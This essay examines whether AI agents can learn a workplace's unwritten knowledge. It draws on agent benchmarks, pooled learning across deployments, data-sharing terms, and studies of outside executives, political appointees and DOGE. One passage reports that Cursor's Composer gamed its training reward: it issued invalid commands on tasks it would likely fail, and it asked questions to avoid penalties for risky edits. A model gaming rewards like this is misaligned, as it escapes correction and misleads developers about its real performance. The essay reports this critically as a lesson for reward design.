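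Saved notes take up less space, but a wrong conclusion in a note can lead to the same mistake every time the agent reads it. An agent can also turn its experience into skill files. On the SkillsBench benchmark, files that agents wrote before trying a task hurt performance. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) reports that an agent scored 53.4% on the same benchmark with skill files it had created and refined, and 59.7% with files written by people. Those two figures don't show how much either set of files helped.

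Another method, prompt optimisation, tests different versions of the agent's instructions on sample cases and keeps those that score best. It can work with few cases, but somebody has to know the right answers, and the chosen instructions may not work on other cases.

Training an agent's weights further can teach it unstated patterns, but the agent may lose earlier abilities. Researchers described this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. Developers can reduce it by mixing old examples with the new ones, or by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of added weights.

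Such training also takes either thousands of examples, which a small committee wouldn't have, or expensive trial runs, according to *AutoOnboarder* (Arora and Liu, 2026).

Even with plenty of examples, the feedback may be unclear. A claims office knows which claims it paid, but may never find out which ones it should have paid. A model trained on supervisors' approvals would learn what supervisors let through, including their mistakes.

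### Trainee-Bench and the second day at work

*The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026) introduces Trainee-Bench, which puts an agent in the position of a company intern. The agent has to attend meetings, audit transactions and plan advertising, often doing several of these tasks at once. The instructions leave out essential clues, so the agent must look for them in files or ask simulated colleagues.

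The learning test used 50 scenarios, each with two to six tasks and lasting two simulated days. The second day had the same types of task in the same order, but with different details. After the first day, the agent was told which steps it had missed. It then used MUSE, a 2025 memory method (distinct from MUSE-Autoskill), to write lessons for the second day. Scores are the average share of steps completed.

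| Model | Tasks | Day one | Day two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | All | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o | Easy | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | Hard | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | All | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Easy | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Hard | 0.21 | 0.24 |

Both models did worse overall with a day's experience. Fu and colleagues explain that the agent wrote lessons about the steps it had missed, but often failed at a different step the next day. It had made few mistakes on easy tasks, so it had few lessons from them, and those could mislead it. It improved slightly on hard tasks, which gave it more to learn from.

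This explanation is plausible, but the comparison is weak. It compares day two with day one, but should also have included a fresh agent on day two. Without that, some of the decline could be due to chance or to harder details on the second day. Oddly, DeepSeek-R1's overall score on day two is higher than its score on either easy or hard tasks, which can't happen if the overall score is a simple average of the same tasks.

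The models were also old. GPT-4o came out in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025. In the benchmark's main test, which didn't measure learning, each completed 13% of the tasks, while the newer GLM-5 completed 45%. A model that struggles with the work may also be bad at learning from it, so the result is weak evidence about current agents.

In a further experiment, people gave GPT-4o increasingly detailed hints on some of the hard tasks. Its score rose from 0.24 to 0.83, while repeated rounds of learning from its own experience had added only about 0.04. The strongest hints may have given it much of the plan, but the result still suggests that GPT-4o could use the missing knowledge when someone supplied it but could not learn it from its own mistakes. In an office, such an agent would depend heavily on colleagues for help.

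### Twelve hours at the same problem

*EdgeBench* found clearer improvement with a newer model, though it measured improvement within one task at a time. Its 134 tasks include software, scientific analysis and professional documents, and agents get at least 12 hours for each. Agents can run their own checks and submit work to a hidden judge, which returns scores or comments.

An agent's best score will rise over time even if it learns nothing, because every attempt is another chance to get lucky. To control for this, *EdgeBench* compared two ways for Claude Opus 4.8 to spend 12 hours on each of 17 tasks. In one, the agent worked continuously and kept its files and feedback. In the other, it made six two-hour attempts, starting from nothing each time, and the researchers counted only the best. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points out of 100, and the restarts averaged 36.1.

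So repeated luck doesn't explain the whole improvement. But the continuous agent kept its unfinished work as well as its lessons. Anyone writing a long program would do better in one 12-hour stretch than in six attempts with the files deleted in between, even if they learned nothing. A stricter test would give a fresh agent the half-finished program without the history of the earlier work.

The benchmark also compared how much different models improved their scores in two hours on 18 tasks where their first attempts had scored about the same. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, gained roughly eight times as much as GPT-5-Codex, from September 2025. ByteDance's researchers estimate that this "learning speed" doubles about every three months. A larger share of the newer models' submissions improved the score, so the gains didn't come only from trying more often. But a model that is better at finding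 bugs would also gain more in two hours, so part of the trend may come from greater skill at the task rather than faster learning.

These agents get a lot of feedback. In one test, GPT-5.5 spent 12 hours reconstructing a published analysis of gravitational waves and raised its score from 42.8 to 67.0. It made 224 submissions, about one every three minutes, and only 27 of them improved its best score by at least a tenth of a point. An agent learning to write grant applications couldn't get feedback from the same committee that often.

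### One agent training another

Arora and Liu's AutoOnboarder is closer to a new employee's induction. One agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.8, trains another agent, the worker. The trainer gets 20 example cases and 12 rounds in which it can change the worker's instructions, model or software. The researchers then test the worker on 180 cases the trainer hasn't seen.

The agent's task is to request an insurer's approval for genetic sequencing. In most cases something is wrong with the patient's record, and the agent must stop and explain the problem. Otherwise it must complete a 37-field form without a mistake. The score weights the two types of case equally. There are 23 types of error, more than there are examples, so memorising the examples isn't enough.

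GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap model, scored 0.028 out of 1 with its original instructions and 0.409 after the trainer rewrote them, with no change to its weights. Most of the gain came from stopping at faulty records, since the model still completed only 2 of the 39 valid forms perfectly.

The process was also very unreliable, so an employer who trained one worker this way could get a good one or a bad one. When Arora and Liu repeated one version of it three times with the same 20 examples, the trained workers scored 0.323, 0.501 and 0.199. The best beat Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored 0.319 without this training, at about a twenty-ninth of the cost per case. The worst withheld 37 of the 39 valid requests.

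### Comparing the same agent with and without its memory

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison that Trainee-Bench lacked. It gives agents a series of related problems in six fields and tests each agent on the same problems with and without its experience from earlier ones. The problems are equally hard in both runs, so any difference in results should come from experience.

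In one series, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have unhelpful names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory searches per question and scores better the fewer it uses. It should need fewer as it learns the database's quirks. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and change formats, so some of what the agent has learned is no longer true.

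The main measure is the share of the possible improvement that the agent achieves:

gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 0.40 out of 1 without experience and 0.55 with it has a gain of 25%, because it improved by 0.15 out of a possible 0.60. The table shows average gains across the six fields.

| How the agent kept its experience | Model | Gain |
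|---|---|---|
| Full record in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% |
| Claude Code, which compresses long records | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% |
| Mem0, software that extracts and retrieves memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% |
| Full record in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% |
| The agent's own notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% |
| The agent's own notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% |

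Every system in the table gained something, though the gains were modest. This counts against the claim that AI with fixed weights can't improve from experience at all. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full record works better than software designed to manage memory. The results for the notepad and the playbook fit that conclusion, but Mem0 did as well as the full record with the same model. The estimates are also imprecise. For GPT-5.4 with the full record, the 95% interval runs from about 11% to 29%.

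The best system learned most clearly in sales forecasting and in monitoring radio channels. The radio task requires little more than remembering which transmitters have appeared before, including those now silent. Much office knowledge is also like this, but remembering it doesn't require subtle judgement. The same system gained very little in poker, working on a codebase and drawing conclusions from medical studies, although experts had judged that all three could be learned. A common failure was to form a wrong belief early and keep it despite feedback. Human newcomers do this too. A 25% gain would be easier to interpret if some of them had done the same series of tasks.

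*Continual Learning Exam* tests later models on 120 series of five assignments. In one series, an engineer lists the bug fixes that affect a company's chip, then uses the list to diagnose a fault, adapt a fix, review security and warn customers. The agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code running Opus 5, completed 47.7% of the assignments when it could revise each one once after feedback, and finished 28 of the 120 series.

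The headline figure understates the agent's performance because it counts assignments the agent never reached as failures. Based on the published pass rates, the agent attempted 378 of the 600 assignments and passed 286, about three-quarters of those it attempted. To pass an assignment, it had to meet every item on a checklist that averaged 27 items.

Neither figure measures learning, since an agent might fail the third assignment because it forgot something from the first or because the third was hard. *Continual Learning Exam* notes that isolating the effect of knowledge carried from one series to the next would require a matched run that erases the agent's stored knowledge before each series.

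### A protocol for testing learning

A claims office could combine the best features of these designs. Suppose it has ten unwritten rules and puts together 80 closed claims, eight for each rule. The agent has to work out the rules from experience.

1. **Change the details.** Names, amounts and wording should differ between claims that depend on the same rule, so that the agent can't succeed by copying an old answer.
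2. **Run an experienced copy and a fresh one.** Both handle the same claims in the same order, with the same model, tools and time. One keeps its notes and records, and the office erases the other's after each claim. If the first may revise its answers after feedback, so may the second.
3. **Add a copy with experience from elsewhere.** This one first works through 80 claims at a different office with different rules. It shows how much of any improvement comes from general practice at handling claims.
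4. **Change a rule halfway through.** The agent should stop using the old rule for new claims, but still apply it to claims that predate the change.
5. **Test for forgetting.** At the end, give the agent new claims that depend on the rules it learned first. If the office has changed the model's weights, it should also repeat some ordinary tasks from outside the office.
6. **Repeat everything.** Use several different orders of claims, and report the spread as well as the average. AutoOnboarder's three results show how misleading a single run can be.

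The figures below are invented, and give the share of the last 20 claims that each copy gets right.

| Copy | Correct |
|---|---|
| Fresh for every claim | 50% |
| Experienced at another office | 56% |
| Experienced at this office | 74% |

Experience at this office raised the agent's score by 24 points, or 48% of the possible improvement. About 6 of those points could have come from practice at any office, and the other 18 came from what the agent learned about this one. If the second and third copies had both scored 74%, the agent would have become better at claims without learning anything specific to this office.

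The office should compare the copies on the same claims, not just look for a rising score. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), which tests whether agents build up useful skill files over 100 related tasks, orders the tasks partly by difficulty, so an agent's score could fall even as it learned a great deal. The office should also record whether experience improves the agent's first attempt, the way it investigates or only its final answer. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) measures these separately for machine-learning research.

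### Learning a task and learning an institution

An agent that passed this test would have learned ten rules about one type of work. An employee who spent the same months in the office would probably also know who answers questions, which supervisor insists on a phone call and whose figures need checking. Much of that knowledge would still be useful if the employee moved to appeals or purchasing.

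The office could test this by moving the agent as well. After handling claims, the agent would start on appeals alongside a copy that had handled claims elsewhere. If the office's own agent does better from the beginning, it has learned something about the office that applies beyond claims. *EdgeBench* can't show this, because each run is confined to one task. The linked assignments in *Continual Learning Exam* are closer to this test, since an engineer's work on one problem has to inform the next.

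*Building Self-Evolving Agents via Experience-Driven Lifelong Learning* (2025) simulates a longer stay in one institution by following a student through college from enrolment. In its tests, better prompts and added memory helped, but agents still did badly at remembering things over long periods and at acting without being told to. Newer models may do better.

Feedback in a real institution is also slower and less honest than in these tests. A colleague may accept a clumsy letter out of politeness, and a judge won't explain which sentence annoyed her. Some mistakes are too damaging to learn from, such as losing a case or offending the only person who can approve a budget. Human newcomers often avoid these mistakes because someone warns them first. An agent could get such warnings too if staff considered it worth warning.

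The length of a test may also matter. Each series in *Continual Learning Bench* contains tens of problems, while people can take months to match their colleagues. After a year, an agent might have thousands of notes, some out of date and some contradicting others. It would have to find the right note when it needed it, and agents searching large collections of skill files lost most of the files' benefit at that step.

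## Pooling experience from many deployments

Someone who changes jobs every four years works in about ten places over a career. If a developer deploys a model in 5,000 institutions, its copies accumulate 5,000 years of work in one year. If the developer combined what the copies learned, the shared model might contain more knowledge of how institutions work than any person has, even if each copy learned slowly.

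Dwarkesh Patel takes this possibility seriously, although he is known for arguing that current models can't learn on the job. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes a future system, which he credits to Beren Millidge, in which agents do jobs and bring what they have learned back to a "hive mind" model that absorbs it in batches. Each agent could be quite specialised, with a general core plus the knowledge its job needs. Patel expected developers to release something they would call continual learning in 2026, but thought that matching people at it might take another five to ten years.

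Patel also thinks people underrate how much of a job is specific to one company. A biologist told him that AI would struggle with one part of her work, deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that a model could easily be trained for it. Patel objects that the training would have to fit the way her lab prepares its slides, and that the next small task in the next lab would need its own training.

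### The case for learning from experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, give a more general reason to want such data. They argue that developers have used up most of the human-made data that could improve a strong model, or soon will. An agent that learns from its own actions keeps producing new data, which becomes more useful as the agent improves. Their main example is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more with the help of proof-checking software.

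They also want agents to learn from the results of their actions, since an expert who judges an action in advance may reject a good idea. In one of their examples, a person who eats a cake and reports whether it was tasty gives better feedback than an expert who only reads the recipe.

AlphaProof's success doesn't carry over easily to institutions, because an office has no software that can check each decision immediately. Silver and Sutton list profit, costs and error rates among the signals an agent could learn from, but it is hard to tell from a firm's profit which of 10,000 emails helped. Silver may have a financial interest in the idea, since Fortune (2026) reports that he left Google DeepMind to found the company Ineffable Intelligence.

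### What the loop needs

Suppose a developer's agents handle supplier invoices at 2,000 firms. To turn that work into a better model, the developer has to do five things.

1. Get each firm's permission to use records of the agents' work.
2. Find a signal of success. If a clerk later reverses a payment, for example, that counts against the agent's decision.
3. Remove confidential facts, such as suppliers' names, prices and bank details.
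4. Train the shared model on what is left.
5. Test the new version and send it back out to the firms.

Removing confidential facts makes pooled experience less useful. For example, an agent may learn that a particular printing firm always sends its invoice before anyone has created an order. This is of little use to the company that buys from the firm unless the firm is named, but the developer's other customers shouldn't see that information. The developer could keep the specific fact in that company's own notes and teach the shared model only that some purchases are recorded after they are made. Even then, deleting names may not protect a firm, because an unusual combination of details can identify it.

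### Coding tools that already do this

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, runs most of this loop. Its Tab model suggests what a programmer might type next and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains a simplified version of the reward. The model gets 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for staying silent. If p is the chance that the user will accept, the average reward for making a suggestion is

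0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so training favours suggestions with more than a 25% chance of success. Cursor needed only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If that 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The model had mostly learned when to keep quiet.

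Cursor later applied the method to Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, tests for new faults and releases the result. In the company's own comparison, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. The gains are small, and Cursor gives no margins of error.

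Composer also learned some bad habits from the loop. Cursor at first discarded any attempt that contained an invalid command, so Composer was never penalized for these attempts and learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions when an edit was risky, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Jackson and colleagues noticed both problems and changed the rewards. In an office, an agent penalized only for reversed payments might learn to pass every difficult invoice to a colleague.

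GitHub, which hosts code and sells a coding assistant called Copilot, has started something similar. It reports that training on data from Microsoft employees raised the rate at which people accepted suggestions, but it gives no figures and doesn't say whether those people worked at Microsoft. If they worked elsewhere, the result would be some evidence that one company's experience helps at other companies.

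None of these results shows that a model has learned how institutions work. Developers accept or reject a suggestion mostly based on whether the code looks right, and much of what makes code look right is the same everywhere. Cursor is exploring versions tailored to particular organisations, which could capture more local knowledge, but each would learn from a much smaller pool of experience.

### What the contracts allow

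Most institutional records are outside these loops by default. Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic may not train models on what business customers submit or on the answers they get, and it must treat both as confidential. However, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* let a business choose to share its data by joining a Development Partner Program, after which Anthropic may train on that data. A business can also have a model trained on its own records for its own use, which gives that model local knowledge but adds nothing to a shared pool.

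OpenAI has promised since 2023 not to train on business customers' data by default, and Google Cloud's terms have included a similar restriction.

Individual users get less protection. Starting 24 April 2026, GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) allows the company to train on data from people with individual Copilot plans unless they opt out, but exempts business plans. Anthropic's consumer terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, also allow training unless the user opts out.

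An employee who uses a personal account at work could therefore add their employer's knowledge to the pool without the employer's agreement. GitHub excludes its enterprise customers' repositories, but other employers have to protect themselves. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* bars staff from using personal plans with the university's code unless they have turned off training and obtained written approval.

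These contracts reflect commercial choices and could change. Anthropic can revise its business terms on 30 days' notice, though not retroactively, and a developer could offer a discount to customers who share their records. A hospital or a bank might still have legal reasons not to share them.

### What carries over to the next institution

Most things a newcomer learns have a part that would help in similar places and a part that wouldn't. The examples below are illustrative.

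| What the newcomer learns | Common to similar places | Local |
|---|---|---|
| Which benefit record to trust | Past payments usually reveal which system staff rely on | This office uses the older system for self-employed people |
| How to identify a cell on a slide | What a macrophage looks like | How this lab prepares its slides |
| How to get a purchase approved | The person who signs may not be the one who decides | Here the deputy decides, and she prefers a phone call |
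| How to negotiate a plea | Courtroom regulars have a usual sentence for common crimes | What that sentence is in this courtroom |

The split limits how much pooling can achieve. Suppose a newcomer needs six months to match an established colleague, and 60% of that time goes on things that similar firms have in common. If the pool captures a share c of the common part, then

ramp-up time left = 6 × (1 − 0.6c) months

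Even if c reaches 1, pooling removes only 3.6 months, and the remaining 2.4 have to be spent at the new firm.

Getting close to that limit may take many deployments. Patel expects diminishing returns, with the first thousand consulting agents each learning a great deal and the next thousand less. He doubts that the millionth would see anything important that all the others had missed. In the invented figures below, 100 deployments capture half of the common part, and each tenfold increase captures half of what was still missing.

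| Deployments | Common part captured | Months left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 6.0 |
| 100 | 50% | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 75% | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 88% | 2.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 97% | 2.5 |

Going from 10,000 deployments to a million saves about ten days.

Nobody has measured the 60%. The Danish survey of managers suggests that, for people, the common part can reach four-fifths in the jobs that take longest to learn. Pooling might save a model less than the formula implies, because the model may already know some of the common part from public text. Arriving with one part already learned would also save less for a newcomer who would otherwise learn both at the same time.

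Patel doesn't expect the first developer with continual learning to leave the others behind, partly because of diminishing returns and partly because he expects rivals to work out the method and copy it, as they have before. But rivals who copied the method still wouldn't have the records, so a developer whose agents already worked in many more institutions might keep some advantage until others caught up.

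### Learning how to learn a workplace

The 3.6-month limit holds only if wide experience supplies facts and habits without helping a newcomer learn the rest faster, but it might also do that. A model that had started work in a thousand offices could pick the right old files to open first, ask useful questions on the first day and recognize an out-of-date manual. If this halved the time needed for the local part, the newcomer would need 1.2 months instead of 2.4.

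There is indirect evidence for this. GPT-3's developers trained it only to predict text, but it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its context, so broad training can improve a model's ability to learn. Models also differed widely in how often they found hidden facts in *Era by Eon* and in how fast they improved in *EdgeBench*. But the models differ in many other ways, and neither test varied how many institutions a model had learned from.

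Patel sees developers' spending as evidence that models are not about to learn on the job. Developers pay for specially built exercises that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel, which would be pointless if models could soon learn these skills at work. He acknowledges the obvious reply, that teaching a common skill once is cheaper than having every copy learn it separately. That reply seems right for Excel, so the spending is weak evidence about how quickly a model could learn one office's habits.

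A developer could test the idea by training copies of one model on records from 10, 100 and 1,000 offices, using the same total amount of data for each, and then deploying each copy in an office absent from all the training data. The results would support the idea only if the copies trained on more offices learned the new office faster (a lower T in the learning-curve formula), not just started out better.

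### What the pool leaves out

Institutions that refuse to share are unlikely to be typical. Law firms, banks and defence ministries have more to keep secret than most, so the pool would contain less about the institutions where inside knowledge brings the most power. It would also contain nothing from institutions that don't use agents, such as a small court that works on paper.

A developer might learn something about an institution from the people it deals with. If agents work for 500 suppliers to one ministry, the agents' records would show how quickly the ministry pays and which objections it drops when a supplier pushes back, but not who inside the ministry made those decisions.

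Mistakes that nobody notices are harder to deal with, because they enter the pool as successes. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payments at each of 2,000 firms. At each firm it gets 50 wrong, and staff notice 20 of them. The developer then has 60,000 wrong payments marked as correct. Adding more firms evens out random errors but doesn't reduce the share of mistakes that go unnoticed. Mistakes may also take a long time to appear. Cursor usually hears from a user within an hour of an edit, whereas an official who takes offence at a letter may not show it until the next budget.

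### Sharing within one organisation

An organisation that won't share its records with a developer can still pool them internally. *Hivemind* (Sundaresan, 2026) proposes a way for employees' AI assistants to consult one another. Each assistant keeps its own memory of the decisions and reasons that come up while its user works with it, and there is no shared model.

Two colleagues, Alice and Bob, agree which subjects their assistants may share. When Alice has trouble with a login system, her assistant can then query Bob's, which finds the reasoning Bob recorded when he solved the same problem three months earlier. Alice gets the answer, credited to Bob, without anyone interrupting him. A central server passes the messages along but can't read them. Sundaresan avoids storing this knowledge centrally because people may share less if their employer can see everything, but he presents this as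 a hypothesis and notes that research on monitoring is mixed.

The design targets the local knowledge that pooling across firms leaves out. So far, the evidence shows only that the software works. Sundaresan ran nine checks on one computer with three made-up users, and all passed. In one, the system found the answer to a question about a "compound registry" in a colleague's notes filed under "drug discovery". The checks involved no real employees and no comparison with ordinary search, and Sundaresan does not claim that the system improves anyone's work.

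The system can also share only what someone has mentioned to an assistant. Sundaresan accepts that this covers at most what Collins calls relational knowledge, and leaves out what a group knows collectively. New employees would benefit least at first. Each connection requires a colleague's agreement, and the system offers no way to find strangers who know the answer, so new employees would have to get to know people before the assistant could learn much from them.

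## Comparing with outsiders put in charge

An AI agent that is slow to learn how a workplace runs could still gain power there if power doesn't require much local knowledge. A company tests this when it hires a chief executive from elsewhere, as does a new government when it sends its own people to run an agency. These outsiders know little about how the place works, but they have formal authority and staff who can explain things to them.

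### How long new managers take

Gabarro (1987), in *The Dynamics of Taking Charge*, found that general managers took up to about two and a half years to settle into new posts, much longer than people had predicted. Outside hires below the top took a similar time, two years, to match the ratings of promoted colleagues.

Burke and McKeen (1994), in *Facilitating the New Manager Transition*, list the phases of a new manager's transition as taking hold, immersion, reshaping, consolidation and refinement. While taking hold, managers learn the basics and fix obvious problems. During immersion they make fewer changes and study the organisation more closely, and during reshaping they use what they have learned to make bigger changes. Staff follow a new manager's orders from the start, but the orders that depend on knowing the organisation come later.

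Managers who already knew the industry took charge much faster than those who didn't, so some of what the others had to learn wasn't specific to the company. A good relationship with the boss also made success much more likely. Gabarro studied fewer than 20 successions, though, and deciding when a manager is fully in charge takes some judgement.

### Outside chief executives

Boards tend to hire outsiders when a company is in trouble, which makes outsiders hard to compare with insiders. A company in decline may keep declining whoever runs it, while one that has had an unusually bad year may recover anyway. Suppose a company that normally earns 8% on its assets earns 2% one year, hires an outsider and then earns 8% again. The outsider may get credit for a recovery that would have happened under anyone. *Why Companies Choose CEOs from Outside or Within* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) describes a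 study of 18,340 appointments in 37 countries. Companies often became more profitable after hiring outsiders, but according to the post, this may only be a return to normal.

In *CEO selection as risk-taking*, Quigley, Hambrick and colleagues (2019) studied 1,027 changes of chief executive at American public companies. They compared each company's return on assets, relative to its industry, before and after the change. In the table, "little change" means the average over up to four years afterward was within 2 percentage points of the earlier level, and "large change" means it was more than 6 points higher or lower.

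| Comparison | Little change, insiders | Little change, outsiders | Large change, insiders | Large change, outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All companies | 45.3% | 24.7% | 27.2% | 39.8% |
| 133 pairs with the same industry, year and similar past profit | 53.3% | 43.6% | 21.1% | 25.6% |
| 326 pairs about equally likely to hire an outsider | 42.6% | 35.0% | 27.6% | 35.6% |

Outsiders had more extreme results in every comparison. But the difference in "little change" falls from about 21 points to 8 or 10 when similar companies are compared, which suggests that much of the difference reflects the kind of company that hires outsiders. Quigley and colleagues report that earlier studies mostly found little difference in average performance after allowing for the companies' circumstances.

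Missing local knowledge could explain some of the extreme results, because an outsider who misreads a company may make serious mistakes. But boards also know less about outside candidates, so they get more surprises, both good and bad. Outsiders may also make bigger changes because the board hired them to. The study can't separate these explanations.

*CEO succession, strategic change, and post-succession performance* (Schepker, Kim and colleagues, 2017) combined 60 samples covering 13,578 successions and found that insiders changed strategy less and had better long-term results than outsiders. If outsiders did worse only because they knew less about the company, the gap should shrink as they learn, although early mistakes can do lasting damage.

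These studies measure how well chief executives use their power, but they are much weaker evidence of whether chief executives have it, because an outsider who misunderstands a company can still have enough power to ruin it.

### Political appointees and career managers

American government agencies offer a closer look at local knowledge, because presidents appoint some agency heads from outside, while others rise through the civil service. *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (Lewis, 2007) compared the two groups using the grades, from 0 to 100, that the Bush administration gave 614 federal programmes. Half of each grade depended on results.

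Programmes run by political appointees scored 5 to 6 points lower than those run by career managers, after adjusting for differences such as programme type and size. Lewis compares this to the gap between a programme at the 5th percentile and one at the 10th.

He then looked for the reason in the managers' backgrounds. About 71% of the career managers had worked in the bureau before running it, compared with 25% of the Senate-confirmed appointees. Managers with that experience scored roughly 4 to 6 points higher. An extra ten months in the post was associated with another 2 to 2.5 points, though the benefit faded for those who had already served many years. Management experience in business or other parts of government made no measurable difference.

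This is fairly direct evidence that knowledge of a particular bureau helps, but it isn't conclusive, because managers may stay longer in programmes that are easy to run, and the estimates became smaller and less precise when Lewis allowed for differences between departments. The grades also partly measure whether a programme has goals and procedures that the White House budget office approves of. Managers who had worked in Congress or the White House did better on the questions about a programme's purpose and design, probably because they knew what political overseers wanted to see.

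Some of the gap may come from how presidents choose appointees. Gallo and Lewis (2012), in *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance*, examined 1,016 programmes and found that those run by appointees from the campaign or the party scored lower than those run by other appointees or career managers. The campaign and party appointees may have been less capable managers in general.

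Heclo (1977) interviewed about 200 appointees and civil servants for *A Government of Strangers*, according to Wikisum's *Heclo*, a set of old student notes on the book. He found that appointees arrive knowing less than their officials and usually achieve more by winning those officials' cooperation than by giving orders. Officials who expect an appointee's plan to fail can say so, suggest another and carry it out, or they can let the plan fail. Experienced appointees seem to agree that officials matter. *Becoming an Effective Political Executive* (Michaels, 2005), which draws on interviews with nearly 50 former appointees, lists "turn to your careerists" first among its seven lessons.

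An appointee can run an agency using knowledge that remains in other people's heads. An AI agent with a director's backing might do the same, but like an appointee, it would have trouble if staff gave it only the help the rules required.

### Brazilian schools after a change of party

In Brazil, a new mayor can bring in new staff. In *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (2022), Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco compared towns where a challenger's party had narrowly won with towns where the mayor's party had narrowly held on. Luck partly decides such close elections, so the two groups of towns should otherwise be similar.

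A new party in office led to more new appointments of both managers and ordinary staff across local services. Test scores in schools the town controlled were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move a typical pupil from the 50th percentile to the 47th or 48th. Schools in the same towns but outside the mayor's control showed no such effect, so a general local problem is an unlikely explanation.

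A loss of local knowledge could explain the results, but upheaval can also disrupt teaching, and the new party may have chosen worse staff. Even counting all of these possible causes, the damage was modest. The schools kept operating, and the new mayors didn't need to know how to teach or run a school to replace the people who did.

### DOGE

President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) by executive order on 20 January 2025. Its stated aim was to modernise government technology and make agencies more efficient. GAO's *DOGE* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, reports that the order told agency heads to give DOGE full and prompt access to all unclassified records and computer systems. MeriTalk's *GAO Says Missing Records Obscure DOGE Ethics, Disclosure Compliance* reports that 206 people held DOGE posts in the president's executive office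 over the following year. Other team members worked inside the agencies.

#### What the teams could reach

The Treasury's payments bureau handles almost 90% of federal payments. FedScoop's *DOGE duo ducked security rules during Treasury stint, GAO finds* describes how one DOGE employee could view, copy and print data from three of the bureau's payment systems. The bureau also mistakenly gave that person temporary power to create, change and delete data in one of them, though GAO found no evidence of changes. A second DOGE employee had no direct access, but could ask the bureau's staff for any payment data, according to a letter from two senators quoted in FedScoop's *Senate Democrats press Bessent for answers on DOGE access to Treasury systems*. Someone who can ask staff for data doesn't need to know how the systems work or what they are called.

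It is less clear what DOGE did with its access elsewhere. GAO reports that teams at four other agencies had access to more than 23 systems, but the agencies didn't supply enough information to show how much the teams could do in them. Two of the six team members at the Education Department had access to its systems, according to FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices*. At the National Labor Relations Board, a team asked for access to personnel systems, but GAO found no evidence that it used them.

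#### Fast cuts and quick reversals

The most drastic change was at USAID, the agency that ran most American foreign aid. Seven weeks after the executive order, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government was cancelling 83% of the agency's programmes, and the State Department took over the rest on 1 July 2025. Rubio had legal authority over USAID, so DOGE didn't do this alone, but the case shows how quickly newcomers can dismantle an agency with the backing of those in charge. Keeping a clinic supplied takes far more knowledge than cancelling its contract, which requires a list of contracts and someone authorised to end them.

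Other cuts soon caused problems. In February 2025, the Energy Department dismissed staff at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons. The Associated Press put the number at up to 350, while the department said it was fewer than 50. The AP reported that the agency's acting head withdrew all but 28 of the dismissals about a day later. The agency's work is public and largely clear from its name, so the dismissals are a doubtful example of failing to understand the institution, though people often cite them as one. Whoever approved the list may have lacked some detail about individual jobs, or may not have checked.

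Missing local knowledge is a slightly more plausible explanation for what happened at the General Services Administration, which manages government buildings. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that the agency had asked hundreds of dismissed employees to return. While they were gone, it had paid to stay in dozens of buildings whose leases it had meant to end or had let expire. The dismissed employees presumably knew things about those buildings that nobody else did. But an agency with too few people would fall behind on its leases even if everything those employees knew had been written down.

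DOGE also had trouble measuring its own results. It claimed tens of billions of dollars in savings on a public website, but Robles (2026) reports in *DOGE took credit for savings that never happened, watchdog finds* that GAO could not substantiate some of these savings and found that others never happened. In 2025, NPR had pointed out that DOGE was counting contracts' ceiling values, the most the government could have spent under them. Anyone familiar with federal contracts would know that the ceiling can be far above the real cost. This is general knowledge about federal contracting, which outsiders could have learned without working at any particular agency.

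#### What courts and officials stopped

A federal judge in New York blocked DOGE's access to Treasury payment systems on 8 February 2025, 19 days after the executive order, though the court later relaxed the restrictions. Another judge limited DOGE's access to Social Security records in March, but the Supreme Court restored it while the case continued. A judge in Maryland ruled on 18 March that DOGE's part in closing USAID probably violated the Constitution. An appeals court suspended his order ten days later, and by then Rubio had announced the cancellations.

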